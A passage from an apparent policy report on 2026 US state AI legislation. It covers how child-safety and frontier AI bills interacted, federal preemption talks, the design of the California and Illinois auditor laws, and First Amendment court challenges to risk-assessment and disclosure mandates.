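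NetChoice (2026), which represents large internet companies, warned Tennessee that the bill would burden a Nashville startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding. Such a company would have been well below both of the bill's revenue thresholds, as summarised in BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026). NetChoice's argument about federal policy was stronger. President Trump's December order exempted state child-safety laws from its proposed preemption, but NetChoice said the exemption did not cover plans for catastrophic risk. Adding frontier rules therefore exposed a child-safety bill to an objection it might otherwise have avoided.

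White House opposition best explains why Utah's bill failed. In *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, Cabrera (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about states legislating on national security. Schultz promised to proceed with Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person. That bill had no frontier AI provisions and passed the House, but it also failed to become law.

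The White House could not have had the same influence over Democrats in Illinois. Legislators there had a frontier bill, SB 315, that two leading developers supported, and they had no obvious need to attach it to child safety. The joined bill may have failed simply because legislators preferred another version. The developers' support probably helped SB 315, although they may also have supported it because they expected it to pass.

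Party control seems to have mattered mainly because Republican legislators, who weren't hostile to the idea themselves, listened to a Republican White House. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by pressure on Utah and other states. The Florida Senate passed an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but the House Speaker, who shared the White House's view of state AI laws, refused to bring it to a vote.

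Illinois passed its frontier bill but not its separate child-safety bill, which counts against Tegmark's view that child safety is the easier cause. Nationally, though, many more states passed laws on chatbots and children than on frontier AI. According to Public Citizen, one such law in Tennessee makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. A child-safety law can evidently regulate how a company trains a model, if legislators are willing to write it that way.

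### The exception for child safety

Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal framework that would override those laws, with exceptions that included child safety.

Supporters of HB 286 thought the exception protected their bill. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of going back on a compromise with Republican voters. In *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, MacKenzie reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for rules on AI, said Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way". ARI called HB 286 a "kids safety bill", which was accurate for half of the bill.

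Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, thought states should regulate AI, but he distinguished a company developing a model in competition with China from one "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). He wanted to intervene only in the second case. His view shows the limits of the child-safety argument, since a politician who shares it may vote for a child protection plan but see no reason to add rules on model weights or internal use.

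On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own recommendations for an AI law, which again proposed overriding state laws but exempted some that protect children. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, rejected the proposal despite those exemptions. In the group's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), he said the federal government should not stop states from passing and enforcing AI safety laws.

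### Trading state AI laws for child-safety laws

Child-safety groups had already helped defeat preemption once, in 2025, when congressional Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a spending bill. Common Sense Media and ARI signed a joint letter against it with Encode AI, a youth-led AI advocacy group, and many others. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a longtime supporter of online safety laws, negotiated a shorter and narrower version but withdrew her support a day later. Congress removed the moratorium, and California and New York passed their frontier laws later that year.

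This is the best evidence that concern for children has helped frontier regulation. It helped by protecting the states' power to legislate, but it created no institution that a frontier regulator could use. Blackburn also wanted to protect musicians and other creators from AI copies, so children were not the only reason for her decision.

Opponents of state AI laws could also use child safety as a bargaining chip. In December 2025, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, accused House Republicans of offering a "toothless" Kids Online Safety Act to win a permanent ban on state AI laws.

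By June 2026, reporters were describing White House talks on such a package. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that officials met conservative family groups, a charity for victims of sexual violence and, separately, companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Blackburn was now the White House's negotiating partner. Her office said the package would contain the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. The office also promised no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

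The package could have kept that promise by exempting child-safety laws and still overridden the frontier AI laws of California and New York. It would then have given children federal protection while removing state rules on risks such as bioweapons without replacing them with federal ones.

The benefit to parents was also uncertain. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act contains a duty of care, the provision easiest to adapt to frontier AI, but the House preferred parental controls. If Congress had traded state AI laws for the House version, it would have given up rules on frontier AI for a child-safety law with almost nothing that could be reused to oversee those systems.

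A federal child-safety law might weaken protection for children. New York's attorney general and 43 others opposed the KIDS Act, the House's wider package, because it could stop states from enforcing their own children's privacy laws.

Some supporters of preemption also disliked the trade. ITIF (2026) supported overriding state AI laws but warned that tying this to separate bills on children and digital copies "could sabotage" the debate on each of them. Loesel (2026), of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued that preemption on these terms would be a "Pyrrhic victory" because age checks and content rules would restrict free speech. The general case for preemption is about cost, and Americans for Prosperity (2026) argued that broad and inconsistent state rules hurt startups most. That worry is reasonable for laws that cover every business using AI, but it applies less to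 a frontier bill like Utah's, which reserved its planning and reporting duties for companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different exchange on 4 June. Their draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft is better suited to catastrophic risk than the package Blackburn was negotiating because it would at least replace state frontier rules with federal ones.

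House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states then signed a letter against its preemption clause. In *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, MacKenzie quotes their warning that a ban on state laws about AI development could block laws on models trained on child abuse material. The lawmakers also said the draft had no federal framework to replace the state laws. That claim seems too strong given the audits in the draft.

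Americans for Responsible Innovation, which promoted that letter, also led a letter to the Senate with the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The two groups compared preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post. They argued that the law had let platforms escape responsibility for foreseeable harm and that preemption would repeat the mistake on a larger scale. The comparison fits a permanent ban on state laws better than a three-year one. But three years is a long time for frontier AI, and Congress might extend a temporary ban if it still had not agreed on a national law.

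Child safety is useful to ARI mainly because it holds a coalition together. A conservative family group and a campaign for AI regulation can sign the same letter because both want states to keep their powers. The June package threatened that coalition by offering some of its members something they had wanted for years. Common Sense Media refused to accept preemption, which suggests that such an offer would not have won over everyone, at least while the federal protections looked weak.

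### Congress after the November elections

The House passed its child-safety package in late June, without agreement from the Senate. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). By September more members of Congress wanted to regulate AI, but there was no consensus and the president still opposed regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

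Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats will be able to demand more in return for preemption and refuse a package that offers only child-safety rules, though Trump can still veto whatever they pass.

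Before then, supporters of online safety legislation hoped to pass it through the annual defence bill. A proposed amendment included a measure from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, mentions no deal on state AI laws attached to it. Durbin, who retires in January, urged colleagues to pass the defence bill in the last days of the session.

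## Outside auditors of AI in California and Illinois

In 2026 Illinois and California each passed a law that requires some AI companies to hire outside auditors. Illinois's law covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, and California's covers harm to children from companion chatbots. If both kinds of audit need the same people, child-safety work could train and pay the auditors that frontier oversight lacks.

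The statutes partly support this idea. From 2029, California's child-safety auditors will almost certainly have to join the same state register as anyone who audits a frontier developer's compliance with California law, but they will not need the separate state designation for expertise in judging AI risks. Illinois's duty to hire frontier auditors begins a year before California's deadline for the first child-safety audits, so Illinois cannot rely on California to train its auditors first.

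### How audits left AB 1064 and came back

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 in February 2025. The April version of the bill would have created a nine-member state board to sort AI products for children into four levels of risk and set standards for auditing them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). Developers would have had to submit to independent audits after 1 July 2028, and summaries of the results would have appeared in a public registry. The committee described the scheme as modeled on the EU's AI Act, which is a general AI law rather than a child-safety law.

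Legislators removed the board and the audits before the final vote. According to Common Sense Media's fact sheet *AB 1064*, the amendments cut the bill's projected cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands. The remaining bill would have banned offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in October 2025 was therefore not a judgment on audits.

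Audits were back by January 2026 in a proposed ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which would have required companies to send the reports to the state. They then appeared in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Bauer-Kahan wrote with Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. An early version would have required the attorney general to write eligibility and ethics rules for auditors (California Legislature, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*). Successive drafts summarised by CalMatters (2026) would also have required every audit report to go to the attorney general, and the attorney general to publish a yearly report on them. The final law includes neither of these reporting requirements.

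### Four laws on auditing

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and SB 1119 the next day. Illinois had enacted SB 315 in July.

| | SB 1119 (California) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces an audit | Operators of companion chatbots that allow children; those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 | Nobody, unless they volunteer | Any company whose controls an auditor checks against state law | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
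| Who does it | An independent outside auditor | An evaluator designated by the state | An auditor on the state register | An outside firm with access to experts in frontier safety |
| Standard | Compliance with SB 1119 | Methods the evaluator proposes when it applies | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks |
| Who sees the result | The attorney general gets a summary, and the public a shorter one | Not specified | The audited company | The public and two state offices, with redactions |
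| Start | First audit by 1 January 2029, then every two years | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |

SB 1119 requires an operator to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. The operator must have a protocol for children who express suicidal thoughts and must limit a child to two hours of chat a day unless a parent changes the setting. The auditor reports whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them. The attorney general can see the whole report only "for cause", and it remains confidential after that (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

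SB 1119 goes further than most child-safety law by requiring some audits before release. After the 2029 deadline, a large operator will need an outside audit before it first releases a new companion chatbot to the public, and before any major change that would increase the danger to children. Amodei wants the same kind of compulsory check for frontier models. But the law does not require a favourable report for release, and the operator itself assesses whether a change to an existing chatbot increases the danger.

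SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), evaluators with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and manages conflicts of interest. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO. Each IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but the law does not require it to report what it found at any company.

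The scheme resembles Leicht's idea of licensed private regulators, except that companies can ignore it. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and stricter safety standards, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Registered but not certified

AB 1405, not SB 1119, requires auditors to register (the bill's text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered AI audit is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 1119 defines its child safety audit in almost the same words, but refers to its own chapter instead of state law in general.

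The drafting of SB 1119 confirms that legislators meant the two laws to work together. The statute contains two versions of its section on audits. One has its own rules on auditors' independence and competence, and would have applied if AB 1405 had failed. AB 1405 became law and should take effect on 1 January 2027, so the version without those rules will apply.

AB 1405 replaces most of them. A registered auditor may not check its own work or have an interest in the client that would impair its judgment. It may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous twelve months, and its team must have the specialised knowledge the audit needs.

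However, most of the first round of audits could take place without AB 1405's rules on independence and competence. Those rules bind only registered auditors, and registration does not become compulsory until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for operators to complete their first audit of chatbots already on the market. For those audits, the main safeguard would be SB 1119's bare requirement that the auditor be an independent third party.

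An exemption in AB 1405 also makes it somewhat unclear whether auditors must register for later rounds of audits. The law must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" audits required by a statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates". SB 1119's audit section should become operative in January 2027, two years before the ban on unregistered auditors begins, so an operator could argue that its auditor never has to register. A court would probably reject this argument, because legislators removed SB 1119's own rules on the assumption that AB 1405 would supply them.

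SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and SB 1119 does not mention IVOs. A child-safety auditor therefore has no legal need for certification under SB 813, but might seek it to attract clients.

California thus uses registration for people who check whether a company obeys the law and certification for people who can judge how dangerous a system is. Child-safety law makes only the first group's work mandatory. Frontier AI oversight has a greater shortage of the second group, but no California law requires anyone to hire them.

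The register could still be useful for frontier AI. California's 2025 frontier law doesn't require outside audits, but from 2029 a developer that chose to have its compliance with that law audited would apparently need a registered auditor. If legislators later made such audits compulsory, AB 1405 would apply without amendment. An auditor who worked only under Illinois law would probably not have to register, because "state law" in AB 1405 appears to mean California law.

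This would extend a general institution, though, rather than a child-safety one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) already described the 2025 bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. SB 1119 adds audits that the law requires and that auditors on the register would carry out.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, and does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering the same ten subjects as the public safety plan in Utah's bill. The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's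 internal controls.

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended company network without help. The auditor would check whether the developer tested for this, compared the result with that threshold and added the safeguards if the model crossed it. If the threshold was far too high, a model that could break into most ordinary networks might go on sale without extra safeguards, and the developer could still receive a favourable report. European platform audits have a similar weakness when auditors adopt the company's own definitions.

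A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable. To check compliance with this rule, an auditor would have to compare the developer's public claims with its unpublished test results, which would bring the audit closer to examining the danger itself. The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but does not specify whether these materials include the model.

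Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (HB 4705), an Illinois House bill covering both child safety and frontier AI, set a tougher standard. It proposed to ban the use or release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". An auditor checking compliance with that rule would almost certainly have had to judge the model. The bill's synopsis provided for audits of large frontier developers but mentioned none for chatbot providers, so the idea of frontier audits in Illinois evidently did not come from child safety.

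The Illinois law may have influenced SB 1119, rather than the reverse. The two share several distinctive provisions. Both let the company restrict an auditor's note-taking and insist that the review take place on its premises, and both require an assessment of how the company has empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance. Illinois enacted its version first, although both states may have drawn on an older text.

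Illinois also requires more public disclosure. A developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving the report, whereas a California chatbot operator publishes only a high-level summary. Parents may therefore learn less about a company's child-safety audit than the public can learn about an audit of the same company's precautions against bioweapons.

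### A simulated child and a simulated network

The overlap between the two kinds of audit depends on whether the auditor only reads records or also tests the product. Neither state's law requires auditors to run their own tests, but good auditors might want to.

An auditor could test a chatbot's replies to a 13-year-old by opening an account with that age and holding hundreds of long conversations. In some, the simulated child would mention suicide, and the auditor would record whether the chatbot referred the child to a crisis line. In others, the auditor would look for romantic talk or advice on hiding the conversations from parents. SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures against both. The auditor would also check whether sessions stopped after an hour, as the default settings require.

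To test whether the same company's model could help with a cyberattack, an auditor would give the model tools and a simulated corporate network to attack, as AISI did with OpenAI's models. Specialists would then judge whether the model had found a new way into the network or repeated a published one, and how much it would help a human attacker.

| What the auditor needs | Replies to a simulated 13-year-old | Help with a cyberattack | Overlap |
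|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program that holds many conversations and records them | The same, plus tools that let the model act on a network | Large |
| Statistics | Enough trials to estimate how often a bad reply occurs | Enough trials to estimate how often an attack succeeds | Large |
| Audit practice | Reading policies, interviewing staff, checking that controls work | The same | Almost complete |
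| Subject experts | Child psychologists and suicide-prevention specialists | Security researchers and network defenders | None |
| Access to the system | The public product, on a child's account | The model with its safeguards off, ideally before release | Small |
| Test site | An ordinary phone or computer | An isolated network with realistic defences | None |
| Care with results | Protection of any real children's conversations; legal permission if images of abuse might result | Secure storage of working attacks and unrepaired software flaws | Small |
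| Security clearance | None; background checks would be sensible | None for a purely simulated network; probably needed if the test uses classified methods | None |

Mostly general auditing skills carry over. A firm that had audited chatbots for several years would know how to plan a test, question engineers and notice when a company's records did not match what it did. It would still have to recruit security researchers and build a secure laboratory before it could say much about cyberattacks.

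Child-safety audits are better preparation for the Illinois law as written than for measuring how dangerous a model is. The Illinois auditor's main tasks are reading policies and checking controls, which overlap most with the work of a child-safety auditor. If legislators later required auditors to run their own tests on models, child-safety experience would be less useful.

### Who will do the work

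SB 1119 will probably produce only a modest amount of work for auditors. California legislative staff cited an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps worldwide, but the revenue exemption will excuse smaller companies until 2032. An operator can cover several comparable chatbots with one audit, and needs a new audit only every two years unless it makes a riskier version. Illinois's audits are yearly, but few companies train frontier models.

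Auditors will have some of the same customers in both states, because both laws use a revenue threshold of $500 million. If a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, a developer that lets children use it could need audits in both states. It might hire one firm for both, and the child-safety fee would help pay for a team that also audited frontier AI. But a firm with two contracts from one client has more to lose by offending it. SB 1119 accepts an audit done for another law if the scope is substantially similar, but an Illinois audit of catastrophic risk would not qualify.

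Just over a year remains to build the expertise needed for Illinois's third-party audits, which become mandatory in 2028. When the bill passed, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* put the time available at about a year and a half. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This would give auditors paid practice in 2027, before any California operator has to complete a child-safety audit.

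Serious investigations are expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, an attack in which an AI model took part. That is nearly twice what Utah expected to spend each year enforcing its whole combined bill. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. These arrangements show how much an evaluator may depend on the company it is investigating, although they do not show that METR's findings were biased.

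All these laws allow the audited company to choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 and the Illinois law forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards. None of the laws prevents a company from replacing a critical auditor with a more lenient one, as X did in Europe.

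A place on California's register also proves little about an auditor's competence. An applicant describes its services and procedures and lists its qualifications, but AB 1405 does not require the state to test them. American toy laboratories, by contrast, must satisfy a specialist accreditation body. The California agency can adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, which could require a frontier audit to include biologists or security researchers.

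However, AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's code as meeting its rules on independence and competence, including any such additional standards. Accounting firms did most of Europe's first platform audits, and they are well placed to win this work too. Their code requires competence, but the accountancy board, which has no obvious expertise in AI, would investigate complaints against them.

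### What happens when an auditor is wrong

The penalties in these laws fall mainly on the audited companies. Illinois can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of SB 1119 and $15,000 for an intentional one, but it is hard to determine how many children a missing audit affects.

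An auditor that breaks AB 1405's rules can lose its place on the register after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 requires only a signed statement that the audit followed its rules, whereas the unused version of SB 1119's audit section would have required lead auditors to certify their results under penalty of perjury.

A favourable audit does not protect a company from lawsuits either. Under a clause quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a case about harm from an AI system. A developer therefore still has a reason to fix dangers that its auditor missed.

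The California laws do not settle whether an injured person could sue the auditor, so ordinary contract and negligence law would presumably apply. An auditor that missed a fault in a chatbot might face claims from a few families, but missing a fault in a frontier model might lead to claims for a disaster costing over $1 billion, far more than a small specialist firm could pay. Such a firm might have to limit its liability by contract or buy costly insurance, and some qualified evaluators may decide not to offer audits.

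## California's design code in court: risk assessments as compelled speech

The safety plans, risk assessments and audits required by these American laws all produce documents. A law that makes a company write a document regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. California's age-appropriate design code lost its risk assessment requirement this way in 2024, when a federal appeals court ruled that the requirement probably violated free speech. AI developers could use the same reasoning against laws that make them publish plans for catastrophic risk.

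### What California copied from Britain

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, a year after Britain began to apply its own code. Beeban Kidron, a British baroness and film director, had campaigned for the British code. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again*, a hostile account, she also drafted the California bill and pushed hard for it.

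The Act applies to businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. Among other things, these businesses have to estimate how old their young users are and set privacy to high by default. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

Before launching a new service, a business also had to complete a "data protection impact assessment". Besides privacy, the business had to consider whether the service's design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, and whether its algorithms or targeted advertisements could harm them. It then had to write a timed plan to reduce each risk before children used the service. The attorney general could demand the assessment but had to keep it confidential. This duty was the part of the Act closest to what Amodei and others want for frontier models.

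### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three tests that judges apply when a law forces a company to disclose information.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate what someone must say, and few laws survive it. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would work.

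Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.

The loosest test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive this test, and states prefer to argue under it.

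In 2018, the Supreme Court struck down notices that California had required from crisis pregnancy centres. Companies have since had more success arguing that a disclosure is controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a local warning about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists disagree at least as much about whether an AI model could escape human control.

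### NetChoice v. Bonta, from 2022 to 2026

The trade association NetChoice sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, before the design code took effect. In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act with a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a lawsuit continues. She assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied and found that the provisions NetChoice had challenged would probably fail even that test.

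While California's appeal was pending, the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a law "facially", meaning in all its uses at once. A challenger now has to set out everything the law does and show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the rest. In August 2024 three Ninth Circuit judges lifted most of the injunction because Freeman had not weighed the law's uses in this way.

The judges kept the block on the impact assessments, however. The ruling, as quoted by Sokhansanj and Arnold, said the assessments required businesses "to opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. The judges objected that a business had to give the state its opinion about what might harm a child, and then act on that opinion by restricting what other people could say on its service. They applied strict scrutiny and thought California had less restrictive options, such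 as encouraging the use of content filters. The facial challenge to the assessments succeeded because every business had to answer the same questions.

NetChoice said the assessments would have turned companies into "roving censors". The civil-liberties group ACLU of Northern California, in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, also welcomed the ruling, but stressed that consumer privacy rules that do not depend on content often raise no constitutional problem. California might therefore have been able to keep an assessment limited to how companies collect and use children's data.

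Freeman blocked the whole Act again in March 2025. This time she reasoned that strict scrutiny applied to every duty in the Act because the test of whether children were likely to use a service depended on the service's content. The same three appeal judges rejected most of her ruling on 12 March 2026. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) held that NetChoice had not shown which activities and businesses the test covered. Smith also revived the requirement to estimate children's ages.

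The Act's limits on using children's data stayed blocked, as did its ban on "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. The judges found these provisions too vague for a business to know what they prohibited. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) counts them among the Act's most consequential, so the ruling was a mixed result for California.

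The Act could still take a long time to have any effect. The law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026) gave 2 April as the earliest date for the revived provisions. But Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California had agreed to hold off enforcement during an earlier round of the dispute and might do so again. It also warned that other states' codes contain terms like those the judges found vague. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the Act, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid such terms. Better drafting can therefore fix the vagueness, but it can't so easily fix the impact assessment, which the 2026 ruling left blocked.

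### X Corp. v. Bonta and state-chosen categories

In September 2024, less than a month after their first ruling on the design code, the same three judges blocked much of AB 587, a California social media law unrelated to children. Platforms had to report how their terms of service defined and dealt with hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to count the posts they had flagged in each category, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*.

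A lower court had upheld AB 587 under *Zauderer*. Smith, writing for all three appeal judges, applied strict scrutiny because the law made a platform "reveal its policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted by AEI, a conservative think tank). A platform with no policy on "radicalization" would have to say so, and saying so would itself be a statement on a disputed subject.

The judges suggested that California could require platforms to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. This should help frontier AI laws that require developers to publish their own safety policies. But Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, quotes a less helpful passage in which the judges say that a company's beliefs do not become commercial speech just because the company wrote them into a policy.

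*X Corp.* also suggests that the design code is only partly to blame. Even if California had never copied the British code, its courts would still have had the 2018 ruling on pregnancy centres and the 2024 ruling on social media. The design code case added a precedent specifically about risk assessments, which is the most awkward of the three for a regulator of frontier developers.

### Age checks do better in court

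In June 2025, the Supreme Court gave states more room to require age assurance in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of the sites' material is sexual and harmful to minors. It applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, and that the burden on adults of proving their age is incidental.

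Masnick and Gellis, who write for Techdirt and oppose such laws, think the Court effectively overturned its earlier decisions and that age checks will spread well beyond pornography. In June 2026 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for Ohio in a case over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Johnson (2026) reports in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the Ninth Circuit had already upheld a California law on addictive social media feeds in September 2025. Johnson, who filed a brief for Common Sense Media supporting the design code, sees the recent rulings as a guide to writing child-safety laws that last.

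These rulings are less encouraging for frontier AI. *Paxton* rests on the difference between what adults and children may see, but instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whether the reader is 15 or 40. American judges have so far upheld age verification, which has the least to offer frontier oversight of the child-safety instruments, and blocked mandatory risk assessments, which have the most.

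### Emissions reports and training data

Two later disputes show how the Ninth Circuit might treat a frontier AI law. One is over two climate disclosure laws that California passed in 2023. SB 253 makes large companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 makes them publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) says SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

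On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they were factual, concerned the company's own operations and mattered to investors. It compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The judges also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8%.

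The majority found two other requirements probably unconstitutional: reporting emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties, which companies would often have to estimate, and the whole of SB 261. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), SB 261 required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, as well as judgments about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. The majority considered these to be value-laden opinions on a contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the full court or the Supreme Court may still review it.

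The other dispute concerns AI directly. AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train generative AI. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, discriminated against its views and took its trade secrets.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints parts of the decision. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. He noted that nothing in the law required developers to discuss bias, which xAI had claimed was the law's real target. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, and thought it too early to decide whether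 California was asking for more than it needed. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse this decision on 18 November, and the court had published no ruling ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California's supporters want the judges to apply *Zauderer*. S.T.O.P. (2026), a group that campaigns against surveillance, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and nutrition facts. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, also supports the looser test for accurate information about products. That is useful backing for California, since free-speech groups often oppose online safety laws.

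Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which regulate frontier developers. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology expects California to win but warns that repeated requests for injunctions could make laws stop and start unpredictably. His group filed a brief supporting the state. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI has already also sued over Colorado's AI Act. The design code has been in court for four years, longer than most frontier models stay in use.

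### Whether a frontier safety plan is an opinion

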